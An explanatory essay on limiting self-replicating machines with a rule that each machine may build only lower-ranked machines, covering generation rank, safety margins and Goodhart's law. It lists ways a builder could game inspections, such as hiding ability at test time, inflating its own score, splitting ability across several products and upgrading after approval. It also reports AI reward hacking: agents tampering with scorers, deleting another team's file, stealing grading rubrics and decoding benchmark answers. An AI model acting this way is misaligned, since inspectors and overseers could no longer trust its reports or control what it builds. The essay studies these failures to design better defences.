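# Defences against metric gaming in schemes that limit machine self-replication

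## What is the rule that machines may build only lower-level machines, and how can a builder game it?

A self-replicating machine is one that can build a working copy of itself from parts or raw materials it finds around it. Engineers have studied the idea since the 1940s. Much of the later interest comes from spaceflight, where sending one machine that makes the rest would cost far less than sending them all. Self-replication also makes people nervous because the machines could multiply quickly. If a machine copies itself once a month, and its copies do the same, there will be 4,096 machines after a year and almost 17 million after two.

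Sitaker (2016), in *Approaches to limiting self-replication*, lists four ways to limit self-replication: make the smallest self-copying unit very large, transmit the building program from a central station, leave one step to a human, or use two types of machine that build each other but not their own type. Alex Ellery, a space roboticist, would cap the number of replication cycles, according to Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe*.

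Another proposal, the lower-level rule, ranks all machines and lets each one build only machines that rank below it. No government, standards body or company appears to have adopted it, it is missing from Sitaker's list, and hardly anyone has written about it directly. Judging it therefore requires reasoning from the rule itself and borrowing from the mathematics of self-reproduction and from fields where people have tried to use a score to control something clever.

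A machine's *level* is the score the scheme uses to rank it, and should track how much the machine can build and do. A *builder* is a machine that designs or makes another machine, called its *product*. A *lineage* consists of a builder, its products, their products and so on. The *inspector* is the person, body or trusted tool that measures levels and approves products.

### Why every lineage should end

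Nobody seems to have published the argument for the rule in full, but it is short:

1. Every machine has a level, which tracks how much it can build and do.
2. A machine may build only products whose level is below its own, and the same goes for each of those products.
3. Levels cannot fall for ever.
4. So every lineage comes to an end.

The lower-level rule forbids a machine from copying itself, because a copy has the same level as the original. It also forbids machines from copying themselves indirectly, through other machines. Sitaker offers his two types that build each other as a safeguard, but the rule would forbid them, because each type would have to rank above the other.

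Levels cannot fall for ever if they are whole numbers, since a line of machines that starts at 100 and drops by at least one each generation reaches zero within a hundred generations. But if scores can take any value, a rule that requires only that a product score lower than its builder lets the line continue for ever. A builder at level 100 may make a product at 75, followed by machines at 66.7, 62.5, 60 and so on, with the *n*th machine at 50 + 50/*n*. Each machine ranks below its builder, but none ever reaches 50. The thousandth has a level of 50.05, and by then the machines are, for any practical purpose, copying themselves.

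"Strictly lower" is therefore too weak, and the rule needs a minimum drop. The drop can be a fixed step. If every product must score at least 5 points below its builder, a lineage that starts at 100 falls to level 5 or below after 19 generations. The drop can also be a ratio, such as limiting a product to half the level of its builder. A ratio also needs a floor, a positive level below which a device can build nothing and no longer counts as a machine, because repeatedly halving 100 never reaches zero.

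With a starting level *L*, a floor *F* and a ratio *r*, the number of generations is the largest whole number *n* for which *L* × *r*ⁿ is at least *F*. This equals ln(*L*/*F*) divided by ln(1/*r*), rounded down. From level 100 to a floor of 5, halving allows 4 generations (50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25), a ratio of 0.9 allows 28, and a ratio of 0.99 allows 298. The ratio matters much more than the floor. Under halving, lowering the floor from 5 to 1 adds only two generations.

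The rule limits how many generations a lineage can have, but not how many machines each member can build. If each machine makes ten products, one builder under the strict halving rule has 10 + 100 + 1,000 + 10,000 = 11,110 descendants after four generations. At a ratio of 0.9, machines that make only two products each would leave about 537 million descendants after 28 generations. The figure of ten is arbitrary, since the first builder may keep making level 50 machines for as long as its materials last.

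The rule slows growth from exponential to polynomial. Suppose every machine makes *b* products a year and none breaks down. After *t* years, generation *k* has roughly (*bt*)ᵏ/*k*! members. With ten products a year for ten years, the fourth generation has about 4 million members. Machines that copied themselves freely at the same rate would in theory number about 3 × 10⁴³ by then. The slower growth is worth having, but anyone who wants a small number of machines will have to add a quota.

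So far, each score has matched what the machine can do. The rest of the argument depends on whether any score can keep doing that.

### The von Neumann threshold

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted the opposite, machines whose offspring could do more than their parents. In the late 1940s he was struck that factories make things simpler than themselves, while living things produce offspring as complex as themselves and, over evolutionary time, more complex ones. The contrast still holds for most engineering. A car plant, for example, makes cars, which don't make anything. According to *Modelling Early Transitions Toward Autonomous Protocells* (2016), electromechanical machines generally lose a great deal of complexity at each stage of production.

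Von Neumann explained this with a threshold, in passages quoted in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026). The threshold concerns "complication", which he described as "the potentiality to do things" and which is close to what a level should measure. Below a certain critical size, he held, complication is "degenerative", so a machine that builds another builds a lesser one. Above that size, machines can build their equals, and the process "can become explosive", with each generation more capable than the last.

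He also showed how a machine could get above the threshold. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) describes the design, which has a constructor A that builds whatever a set of blueprints describes, a copier B that duplicates blueprints, a controller C that runs A and B, and the blueprints for all three. C first has B copy the blueprints, then has A build a new A, B and C from them, and attaches the copy to the result. The offspring is complete because the machine uses the blueprints both as instructions to follow and as a text to duplicate.

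The blueprints can also describe a further device D that the parent does not have. The parent then builds A, B, C and D and attaches the enlarged blueprints, producing a machine with an ability the parent lacks. Every later descendant also has D. *From Idea to Reality*, a history of the early work on self-reproducing machines, traces how von Neumann expected changes to the blueprints to yield offspring capable of more complex tasks than their parents. He was aiming for this result, which the lower-level rule is meant to prevent.

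The rule constrains only machines above the threshold, which could otherwise build their equals. Machines below it can build only lesser machines, so their lineages die out with or without the rule. The machines that the rule constrains are also the most able to get around it.

### Generation rank

Von Neumann never defined complication precisely or calculated where the threshold lies. According to *On the Seeding of Self-Reproducing Systems* (Menezes and Kabamba, 2008), nobody published a calculation for about sixty years after him. Pierre Kabamba's group at the University of Michigan then supplied one, based on a quantity they named generation rank.

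The definition of rank starts with a collection of machines, M₀, and a stock of resources they can use. M₁ is the set of machines in M₀ that can build at least one machine in M₀, M₂ is the set of those that can build at least one machine in M₁, and so on. Each set is contained in the one before. A machine's rank is the number of the last set it belongs to, so a machine in M₂ but not in M₃ has rank 2. If a factory builds assembly robots, which build drills, which build nothing, the drills have rank 0, the robots 1 and the factory 2. A machine that can copy itself belongs to every set, as does any machine that can build such a self-copier. Menezes and Kabamba say these machines have full rank.

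Rank therefore counts how many further generations a machine can give rise to. It must fall from parent to offspring, because if the factory of rank 2 could build another machine of rank 2, the factory would belong to M₃ and have a rank of at least 3. Kabamba, Owens and Ulsoy (2011), in *The von Neumann threshold of self-reproducing systems*, prove that in most cases rank drops strictly and irreversibly from parent to descendant. The drop is avoidable if and only if the parent's rank meets a threshold, which they identify with von Neumann's. From this they derive a second threshold, the least information that can specify a machine whose descendants do not degenerate.

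Kabamba and colleagues tested the theory on a simulated robot arm that has two joints and moves in a plane. The arm assembles another arm from components, placing each with some error, and reproduction succeeds if every component lands within a set tolerance. Without correction, the errors grew from one generation to the next, because an arm assembled slightly wrong places parts slightly worse, until the process failed. When the arm could sense its errors and correct them by feedback, reproduction succeeded. The thresholds the team computed predicted both results. This was a small simulation of a simple arm, but an inspector should notice how small the change was. Adding a sensor and a feedback loop turned a lineage that dies out into one that need not, without making the arm longer, stronger or more versatile.

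Inspectors need other measures of level because they cannot read off a machine's generation rank. First, working out the rank requires knowing what every machine in the collection can make from every available resource, which is most of what the inspection is supposed to find out. Second, rank depends on the resources available. Adding one item to the stock, perhaps a motor that the factory could not make for itself, may turn a machine of rank 2 into a self-copier without any change to the machine. Von Neumann made a similar point about automata generally. In a lecture that *From Idea to Reality* quotes, he thought it meaningless to call an automaton good or bad "without telling in what milieu it operates".

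A working scheme therefore has to use a stand-in for a machine's level, such as the length of its blueprint, the variety of parts it can handle or its marks on a set of practical tests. Even this is hard for AI systems, because Zhang and colleagues note that no single-number measure of a language model's complexity is currently available. A stand-in can also directly undermine the argument for the rule. Freitas and Merkle cite the researcher Barry McMullin's remark that universal construction, the ability to make anything from a given set of parts, is overkill for a machine that only has to copy itself, and that "much lesser capabilities would suffice". A machine could then score low on general ability and still have full rank. For example, few scoring schemes would place a bacterium above a car plant, although only the bacterium copies itself.

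### Goodhart's law

Even if inspectors find a score that tracks ability well across the machines they know, it will probably stop doing so once builders have to design around it. The British economist Charles Goodhart noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to break down when governments used them for control. Goodhart's law is usually shortened to "a measure that becomes a target ceases to be a good measure".

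Even an honest builder can produce a machine that is more capable than its score indicates. Suppose a score differs from a machine's real ability by a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. An inspector who checks a randomly picked design will seldom be badly wrong. But if a builder draws up 1,000 designs that all score 50 and chooses the one that does its job best, that design will have a real ability of about 66, because the largest of 1,000 such errors averages about 3.2 standard deviations. The builder looked only for the most useful machine that the rule allows, and this search selects the designs that the score underrates most. A builder that can generate and compare more designs will find larger errors.

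A builder games the rule when it meets the measured requirement but defeats the requirement's purpose, whether innocently, as in this case, or deliberately. A builder can do this in at least six ways, most of them familiar from other kinds of regulation.

- A product can hide ability at inspection. Its control software recognises the test bench and leaves its welding routine unused until it has been installed on site.
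- The builder can inflate its own score, since the rule compares two numbers and only one of them belongs to the product. A machine of real level 60 that has memorised the answers to the test may score 100, and can then build products at 90 that outclass it.
- Measured abilities can make way for unmeasured ones. If the level depends on speed, reach and number of tools, the builder makes a slow machine with short arms and three tools that is very good at designing other machines.
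- Ability can be spread over several products. One mills metal, another winds motors and a third writes control programs. Each scores below the floor because it can build nothing alone, and together they can build all three again.
- Upgrades can come after approval. A robot passes at level 40 with a small processor and an empty tool mount, and fills both the following week.
- Or the missing ability can lie outside the machine altogether. The inspected robot has no blueprints and cannot make circuit boards, so it looks sterile. Then it downloads the blueprints and orders the boards.

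The case of the three machines is well grounded in the mathematics of replication. Gitik (2018), in *Optimal Seeding and Self-Reproduction from a Mathematical Point of View*, rewrites Kabamba's theory so that sets of machines do the building, because several robots may have to work at once to produce a new one. A set is self-replicating if there are resources from which it can regenerate itself, even if no member can copy itself alone. Gitik wanted to find the cheapest seed for a space colony, a subset of the robots that can build all the others. The result is also a warning for inspectors, because approving the seed one robot at a time amounts to approving the colony. Menezes and Kabamba add that systems in which a parent needs its own offspring's help to copy itself are common, both in cell chemistry and in some manufacturing.

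A builder can also combine these routes. If the ratio is 0.9, a builder at level 100 can make an exact copy of itself that holds back enough at inspection to score 90. If inspectors test the copy afresh when it later applies to build, and it shows its full 100, it may make another copy that scores 90. This can continue indefinitely, with each copy hiding only ten points. Inspectors can make this harder by using the copy's first score to set the limit for what it builds. The next copy must then score 81 and the one after that about 73, so each generation has to hide more than the last. This precaution takes little effort, but it only helps if there is a limit to how much ability the builders can hide.

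### How often capable systems cheat

Even if all of these routes exist, builders may not take them often. No one has tested an AI system on the lower-level rule, so the nearest evidence is how AI systems behave when they must pass an automatic check to succeed. Researchers call it reward hacking when a system passes the check without doing the task.

Gray Swan, an AI security company, began publishing regular measurements in December 2026. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often AI agents, which are models that work through a task on their own using software tools, cheated on ordinary work. It covers 20 models, eight of which are in the table, and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. The rates for the two Claude models, Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash come from a Chinese press report on the same tests, 东方财富网's *AI 作弊率测试出炉* (2026).

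| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The kinds of cheating that Gray Swan counts match the worry about levels fairly well. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, lists tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared file store, deleted a large file that another team was still using. Faisal also gives an uncertainty range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5, so small differences between models mean little, but the difference between 1% and 60% is meaningful.

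In this table, more capable systems do not always cheat more. GPT-6.2 Astra is among the strongest public models and has the lowest rate, 0.8%. Training evidently makes a large difference. But a rate of 0.8% is more worrying for replicators than for office work, because a single machine that can copy itself is enough to start a lineage that does not end. If builders gamed the approval of 0.8% of the 11,110 machines in the earlier example, that would be about 89 machines. The rate comes from software tasks, so this calculation illustrates the scale and is not a prediction. The tracker also counts only the cheating that Gray Swan detects.

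Cheating is more common when the check is visible and passing it is all that counts, as it is for a builder under a published rule. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments on more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. When Vaid told agents that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of them cheated in the first round, before they could have seen anyone else do it. Of the agents who then saw a teammate's cheat accepted, 94% cheated too. Rejection was only a weak deterrent, as 34% of agents cheated after an AI reviewer had turned the cheat down. This suggests that other builders may still learn the trick from a design that inspectors refuse, if they get to see it.

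Some systems have tried to cheat the test itself. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), a survey by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies AI risk, collects cases from that year. In one, the independent evaluator METR found that Claude Opus 4.6 tried to reward hack in about 80% of its runs on an early version of a programming test, and tried elaborate ways of stealing the grading rubric. In another, the same model sometimes worked out which benchmark it was facing, then found the answers online and decoded them. The later Claude models in Gray Swan's table do much better, but on different tasks. Tasks differ so much in how easy they are to cheat on that I would not read the gap between 80% and 4% as pure progress.

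The UK's AI Security Institute reports in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* that it found cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. It notes that cheating can spoil a test result, because a model may seem to have an ability when it has only exploited the task or its environment.

### What to assume about the builder

A defence of the rule should therefore assume a fairly unfriendly case, in which the builder knows the metric, either from what the inspectors published or by inferring it from past approvals. The builder can draw up many designs and submit the one that suits it, and the inspectors cannot tell whether it intends to deceive. A builder that works in secret and submits nothing is a different problem, because it breaks the rule outright and no improvement to the metric would stop it.

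The builder may also be better than its inspectors at designing machines and foreseeing what those machines can do. The size of this advantage is the *capability gap*. When the gap is small, inspectors can hope to think of most tricks before the builder does. When it is large, they are like a beginner watching a chess grandmaster, who can confirm that every move is legal but cannot see the checkmate coming.

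## How wide must the safety margin below the builder be?

Inspectors can allow for an unreliable score by requiring products to measure well below their builder, not just below it. They could, for example, let a builder at level 100 make only products that measure 70 or less. This required gap is the *margin*. So far, its only purpose has been to bring every lineage down to the floor in a limited number of generations. It must also be wide enough that a product scoring 70 really is below 100.

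Nobody seems to have worked out such a margin for self-replicating machines. The algebra here follows from the rule, but most of the evidence on how far a score can drift from the true value is from AI research.

A product may score too low because the measurement was noisy, because its builder picked a design that the metric happens to underrate, or because the product is hiding something.

### Noise and selection

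Laboratories usually handle random measurement error by setting the pass mark a little inside the real limit. Suppose the real upper limit is 70 and each test has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 points. With a pass mark of 70, a product whose true level is exactly 70 passes half the time. A pass mark of 61.8 cuts that chance to 5%, and one of 54.5 cuts it to one in a thousand. Lowering the pass mark also makes more harmless products fail. A product at level 60 fails 36% of the time when the pass mark is 61.8 and 86% of the time when it is 54.5. ISO/IEC Guide 98-4 (2012) describes the choice as a balance between consumer's risk (accepting a bad item) and producer's risk (rejecting a good one).

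Random error is the easiest part to handle because repeating the test reduces it. Averaging 25 independent tests reduces the standard deviation from 5 points to 1. But inspectors need to count every attempt. If a builder can resubmit a rejected machine without limit, a machine with a 5% chance of wrongly passing each time has a better than even chance of passing at least once in 14 tries.

Repeating the test doesn't reduce selection error, where the score is perfectly repeatable but wrong for this particular design. *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that anyone who picks the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if no estimate is biased. In its example, quoted in the online article *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth exactly zero, but if the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest averages 0.85. Under the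 lower-level rule, the surprise is a design that is more able than its score suggests. In the earlier example, the best of a thousand designs that all scored 50 had a real ability of about 66.

With normally distributed errors, the largest of *N* errors grows very slowly, roughly as the standard deviation times √(2 ln *N*). That gain of 16 points would rise to only about 24 for a million designs and 30 for a billion, which a margin can cover.

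But errors need not be normally distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proved that the damage from optimising a measure depends critically on how often very large errors occur. If the chance of an error larger than *x* falls only as 1/*x*², going from a thousand designs to a million multiplies the largest error by about 32, compared with 1.5 for normal errors. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extended the analysis to errors that are correlated with the goal. When goal and error are both normal and the goal varies more, raising the measure still raises the goal. In the paper's heavy-tailed example, raising the measure drives the goal to its minimum.

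Nobody knows which case applies to machine levels, but there is some reason to fear that it is the heavy-tailed one. In the simulation by Kabamba and colleagues, an arm whose line dies out differed only by a sensor and a feedback loop from one whose line could continue indefinitely. If this difference is scored as a minor upgrade, the score may be wrong by a few points as a measure of general ability, but wrong without limit about how many generations the machine can produce.

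### How much hiding a margin can absorb

Let *B* be the builder's true level and *T* the product's. If the product hides a fraction *a* of its level, it measures (1 − *a*)*T*. Inspectors accept it if that is at most *rB*, so the most capable product that can pass has a true level of

*T* = *rB* / (1 − *a*).

This is below *B* only if *r* < 1 − *a*. The safety margin, as a share of the builder's level, must therefore be larger than the share of its own level that a product can hide.

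A limit of *r* = 0.7 therefore works if products can hide a fifth of their level, but fails if they can hide two fifths. The table gives the true levels in a lineage where each machine builds the best product it can get approved and reveals its true level when its turn comes to build.

| Generation | Nothing hidden | *a* = 0.2 | *a* = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 70 | 87.5 | 116.7 |
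| 2 | 49 | 76.6 | 136.1 |
| 3 | 34.3 | 67.0 | 158.8 |
| 4 | 24.0 | 58.6 | 185.3 |

The last column assumes that the builders can design machines better than themselves. If they can't, they can still copy themselves, which requires hiding only 30%.

A builder can also gain room by raising its own score. If its score is (1 + *i*)*B*, the condition tightens to *r* < (1 − *a*)/(1 + *i*). In the column that looked safe, where a fifth of capability is hidden, *r* must be below 0.64 if builders can also inflate their own scores by a quarter. At *r* = 0.7, each generation can be 9% more capable than the last.

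If a machine hides a fifth of its level when tested as a product and adds a quarter when tested as a builder, its score jumps by 56% between the two tests. Inspectors who keep records can use the lower score, so inflation helps only the first builder, which was never tested as a product. Carrying scores forward also forces each copy in a line to hide more than the last. At *r* = 0.7, the first copy must hide 30% of its level, the second 51% and the tenth 97%.

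Noise and selection can lower a product's score further. If together they take off up to *e* points, the product's true level can reach (*rB* + *e*)/(1 − *a*), and the condition becomes *r* < 1 − *a* − *e*/*B*. With a fifth of the true level hidden and 16 points of selection error, *r* must be below 0.64 for a builder at level 100 and below 0.48 for a builder at level 50.

Because *e* is a fixed number of points, it matters more for weaker machines, so a ratio that looks safe at the top can fail further down. With the same errors, halving gives true levels of 100, 82.5, 71.6 and 64.7, which eventually settle at about 53, or *e*/(1 − *a* − *r*). The line of machines would end only if those at level 53 could build nothing anyway, or if the inspectors carried scores forward.

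A ratio also requires a scale with a real zero. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) warns that the gap between a proxy and the true score changes with the proxy's units and starting point, and the same is true of the margin. If an inspector added 100 to every score, a builder that had scored 100 would score 200, and *r* = 0.7 would limit it to products that had scored at most 40, rather than 70.

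### Does hiding get easier for better builders?

The required margin depends on how large *a* is and whether skilled builders can increase it. No one has measured *a* for machines that build machines. The closest experiments use reward models, AI models that learn to score answers as people would. These correspond to the inspectors' metric.

The classic study is *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022). Because asking people is expensive, the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters to supply the true, or "gold", score. They trained smaller proxies, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on its judgements. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, separately by reinforcement learning and by best-of-*n*, which generates *n* answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest, much as a builder might draw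 up many designs and submit one.

The gold score rose and then fell while the proxy score kept rising. Under best-of-*n*, the gain in gold score followed *d*(α − β*d*), where *d* measures how far the chosen answers have moved from the model's usual ones, and α and β depend on the proxy. The gain peaks at *d* = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues proposed the formula from results with *n* up to 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so they allowed more optimisation before the gold score began to fall.

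Gao and colleagues found that a language model with 6 billion parameters exploited the proxy no more than one with 1.2 billion. This is reassuring about the effect of skill, but they compared only those two sizes. They also thought their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy deliberately, and warned that the trends might not hold once models could. Models have since tried to steal grading rubrics, so the warning now applies.

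More recent work estimates how much more testing a better optimiser requires. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons between answers. They found that the best achievable true gain grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* the amount of optimisation. The smaller term sets the limit, and optimising far beyond log *M* risks reducing the true gain. For a search through *N* candidates, *K* is about ln *N* − 1, so *M* has to grow at least in proportion to *N*. If a builder simulated ten times as many designs, its inspectors would need at least ten times as much test data, and they may have to build and run real machines to get it.

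These experiments probably understate how large the gap between score and real ability could be under the lower-level rule. Their optimiser raises the proxy score and finds only the gap that this produces, which *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* distinguishes from the largest gap that exists. A builder under the lower-level rule instead holds the score at the limit and maximises real ability, which amounts to searching for the largest gap.

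The evidence on whether stronger models game metrics more is mixed. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 programming tasks, with visible tests of each feature and hidden tests that combine the features. All the models did almost perfectly on the visible tests, and the stronger ones did better on the hidden tests, so the gap between their two scores was smaller. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) used tests that contradict the instructions, so a model can pass only by cheating. The more capable models generally cheated more often on these tests, although newer Claude models cheated less than an older one.

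I think these results are consistent, because a strong model has less reason to cheat when it can do the job honestly but can cheat more effectively when it can't. Under the lower-level rule, no builder can honestly get approval for a machine equal to itself, so its situation is closer to the one in *ImpossibleBench*.

The product's complexity seems to matter as much as the builder's skill. In experiments by Zhao and colleagues, the gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in program size. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. One agent's "compiler" was a 2,900-line table of memorised test inputs. Program size explained only about a fifth of the variation, however. Giving the agents longer to search did not reliably close the gap and sometimes widened it. A margin that suits drills and conveyor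 belts may therefore be much too narrow for a product that can itself build things.

Inspectors also cannot count on *a* rising gradually. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that, in the environment it tested, visible cheating appeared only above a certain model size, once the models had also learned to predict what the evaluator would accept. If hiding works like that, inspectors who set their margin by watching weaker builders will get no warning.

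In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue more generally against relying on any fixed score. They prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent that optimises a fixed proxy does worse than an agent that knows nothing, unless the proxy contains an enormous amount of information about what people want. They suggest that a coding agent's proxy might need millions or billions of terabytes. Their main theorem assumes that learning about one outcome reveals nothing about any other. This assumption is too pessimistic for machines, since an inspector who has taken one drill apart knows a good deal about the next. But they also prove that a modest proxy can be useful if the agent's capabilities are limited by the right amount, which suggests that inspectors may achieve more by limiting builders than by refining the score.

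For some measures, *a* has a physical limit, because a product's mass, number of motors and workspace size are hard to hide. But a product can hide almost all of its software's abilities by not using them. If the level is based on performance tests, inspectors should therefore assume that *a* is close to 1 for a skilful enough builder, in which case no ratio *r* that permits useful products satisfies *r* < 1 − *a*.

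### A ratio or a ceiling

Inspectors could instead set one ceiling for all products, whoever builds them, below the von Neumann threshold, the level of complexity under which machines can make only simpler machines than themselves. If the threshold is *V* and products can hide a fraction *a* of their complexity, the ceiling must be below (1 − *a*)*V*. With a threshold of 60 and two fifths hidden, the ceiling must be below 36.

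A ceiling has two advantages over a ratio. The builder's own score doesn't matter, so inflating it gains nothing. Errors also don't build up across generations, because the line of a product that is truly below the threshold dies out even if nobody inspects its descendants. Under a ratio, a strong builder can have many generations of descendants above the threshold. If *r* is 0.7, a builder at level 1,000 may make a product at 700, and its line stays above a threshold of 60 for seven generations, each with opportunities for gaming.

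Nobody knows where the threshold is. Kabamba and colleagues calculated it for one simulated arm, and adding a single part to the available stock can move it. A ceiling set too high fails completely, since a product just above the threshold can start a lineage that never ends. Builders can also design products to sit just under a fixed limit, as chipmakers did with export limits. It would be sensible to apply the ratio and the ceiling together. The ceiling would stop small errors from accumulating, and the ratio would still slow a lineage down if the ceiling turned out to be too high.

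### Hall's two nanofactories

The nanotechnology researcher J. Storrs Hall devised an example, published in Foresight Institute's *Self-replicating machines and risk*, that is a problem for both. It involves two imaginary nanofactories, machines that build objects with atomic precision. One turns canisters of acetylene gas into tiny blocks and assembles the blocks into products. The other takes in cassettes of ready-made blocks and only assembles them.

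The block-fed factory has "maybe 10%" of the gas-fed factory's functions, but Hall thinks it would be fairly easy to make it copy itself. A machine that only assembles blocks can probably be made of blocks itself. The gas-fed factory would need perhaps 100 times as much mechanism to make all its own parts. Both factories can make the same range of products. The gas-fed factory can also make the block-fed one, but neither can make the gas-fed factory.

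Suppose inspectors score the factories by the number of functions they perform, with the gas-fed factory at 100 and the block-fed one at 10. If *r* is 0.7, the gas-fed factory may build anything that scores up to 70, so the inspectors would approve the block-fed factory, which can copy itself. The rule still forbids it to do so, but later inspections would have to enforce that. A ceiling does no better, because it would have to be below 10 to exclude the block-fed factory and would then also exclude most useful machines. No threshold on this scale can separate the machines that copy themselves from those that don't, because the block-fed factory can copy itself but scores lower than the gas-fed one, which doesn't.

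Hall concludes that self-replication is "essentially worthless as a criterion" for judging the risk of accidents or abuse. Using Iran as his example, he says the gas-fed factory would do more for a government trying to acquire the whole technology.

Hall is right about abuse, since a machine can be dangerous in the wrong hands without ever copying itself. But the lower-level rule is meant only to prevent runaway copying, and for that purpose the example is evidence against measuring level by general ability. Hall himself remarks that self-replication is counter-intuitive "if you try to view it as a capability". His earlier paper, *Architectural Considerations for Self-replicating Manufacturing Systems*, instead defines a system as self-replicating if it makes every kind of working unit it contains, even if materials, energy and control all come from outside. This is *closure*, the ability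 of a machine to rebuild every part of itself from the inputs available to it.

Measuring generation rank, the number of further generations a machine can give rise to, would have caught both factories. The block-fed factory has full rank because it can copy itself when supplied with blocks. The gas-fed factory also has full rank, because it can build a self-copier. Without the cassettes, the block-fed factory makes nothing, so an inspector has to ask where the blocks come from as well as what the machine can do with them.

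### What a wide margin forbids

Any margin, however thin, gives up some of the benefits of self-replication. Hall compares a simple molecular robot arm with a complex system of about 100 specialised production lines. A single arm would need over 600 years to build the complex system directly. If the arm first copied itself for 17 generations, giving 131,072 arms, the whole job would take 21 and a half days. The lower-level rule forbids the fast route because it involves copying, and the slow route because the product is at a higher level than its builder. These designs exist only on paper, and the rule is meant to prevent those 17 doublings, but the example shows how much of the appeal of self-replication is lost under the rule.

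A wider margin rules out more useful products. If products can hide two fifths of their level and selection adds 16 points, a builder at level 100 needs *r* below 0.44. An honest builder may then make nothing above level 44, while one that exploits every weakness can still make a product at almost 100. The margin restricts honest builders the most, and it can also give them a reason to cheat. Someone who needs a machine at level 60 can get it honestly when *r* is 0.7, but not when it is 0.44.

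How much a wide margin matters depends on what the level measures. If it measures general ability, a wide margin may forbid a highly capable surgical robot that cannot make screws. If it measures how close a machine comes to closure, the robot scores near zero and passes under almost any margin. The restriction then falls mainly on machines that make parts for other machines, so inspectors could set a much wider margin.

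## Does checking several metrics at once stop gaming?

A margin fails when a builder can hide too much from a single score. Inspectors could instead use several metrics, so that a builder would need a design that scores misleadingly low on all of them. For example, a builder can hide a robot's welding routine from a performance test, but inspectors can still see its welding arm. How much this helps depends on whether the metrics have different weaknesses and how inspectors combine them.

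### Candidate measures of level

Research on replicators offers several measures, though none was designed for the lower-level rule. *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication* (Chirikjian, 2022) describes the *degree of self-replication*, the complexity of the whole machine divided by the complexity of the parts it starts from. If the parts vary a lot, the divisor is the complexity of the most complex part. The robots built so far, which snap together a few ready-made modules, might score in the tens or hundreds, while a bacterium, which builds itself from small molecules, might score in the millions.

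A builder can lower this ratio without changing the machine. Suppose complexity is a count of simple parts, and a robot copies itself from 1,000 of them. Its degree is 1,000/1 = 1,000. If a supplier delivers the same parts as ten modules of 100, the degree falls to 1,000/100 = 10. Making the robot more capable can lower the ratio even further. If it starts from loose parts again but also includes a bought computer that counts as 500 parts, its degree is 1,500/500 = 3.

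How to do the count is also open to argument. Chirikjian suggests counting rigid parts, adding up the operations or energy needed to make something, or measuring the length of the program that would produce it. These methods can give different results, because counting gears doesn't capture what they do once assembled into a transmission. Inspectors would have to choose one method in advance. Otherwise, the builder would use whichever gave its product the lowest score.

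In *A Universal Framework for Analysis of Self-Replication Phenomena* (2009), Bryant Adams and Hod Lipson measure replication by comparing the future of a place that contains a machine with the future of the same place without it. For each case, they add up how much of the machine, or of anything sufficiently similar, is present over time. *Self-replicability* is the logarithm of the ratio of the first total to the second. A positive value means that the machine's presence leads to more machines like it.

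A machine's replication score depends on where it is tested. Snowshoe hares replicate well in a northern forest, poorly in a desert and terribly in deep space. Adams and Lipson expect a Lego robot built by Chirikjian and others to score highly beside a track with the right parts laid out, and about zero anywhere else. A builder can therefore lower the score by having its product tested in an unsuitable place. It can also make copies just different enough to fall outside the inspectors' definition of "similar". The measure itself needs some repair before anyone could use it for this purpose, because it gives an infinite value to anything that could only have reached a place by someone putting it there, so a hammer left on the Moon would score as highly as a self-copying factory.

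Another option is *description length*, the length of the shortest complete instructions for making a machine, written in a language that the inspectors choose. Its main advantage is that a builder can prove its product scores low. A builder that claims a million bits are enough can hand over a description of that length, and the inspectors can run it through a trusted interpreter and compare the result with the machine. Such a description is a *certificate*, evidence that inspectors can check even if they could not have produced it.

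No general method can prove that a long description has no shorter equivalent, so inspectors cannot tell whether a builder has inflated its own score by padding its blueprints with junk. This is another reason to prefer a fixed ceiling to a ratio.

However, a ceiling doesn't help with a product that learns. Von Neumann's complexity was about what a machine can do, or "how involved its purposive operations are" in a passage that Freitas and Merkle quote. A short description can specify a machine that does a great deal. The code that trains a language model is tiny compared with the information the trained model contains. A robot with a short learning program, a camera and a network connection could leave the factory with a very low score and acquire most of its abilities afterwards.

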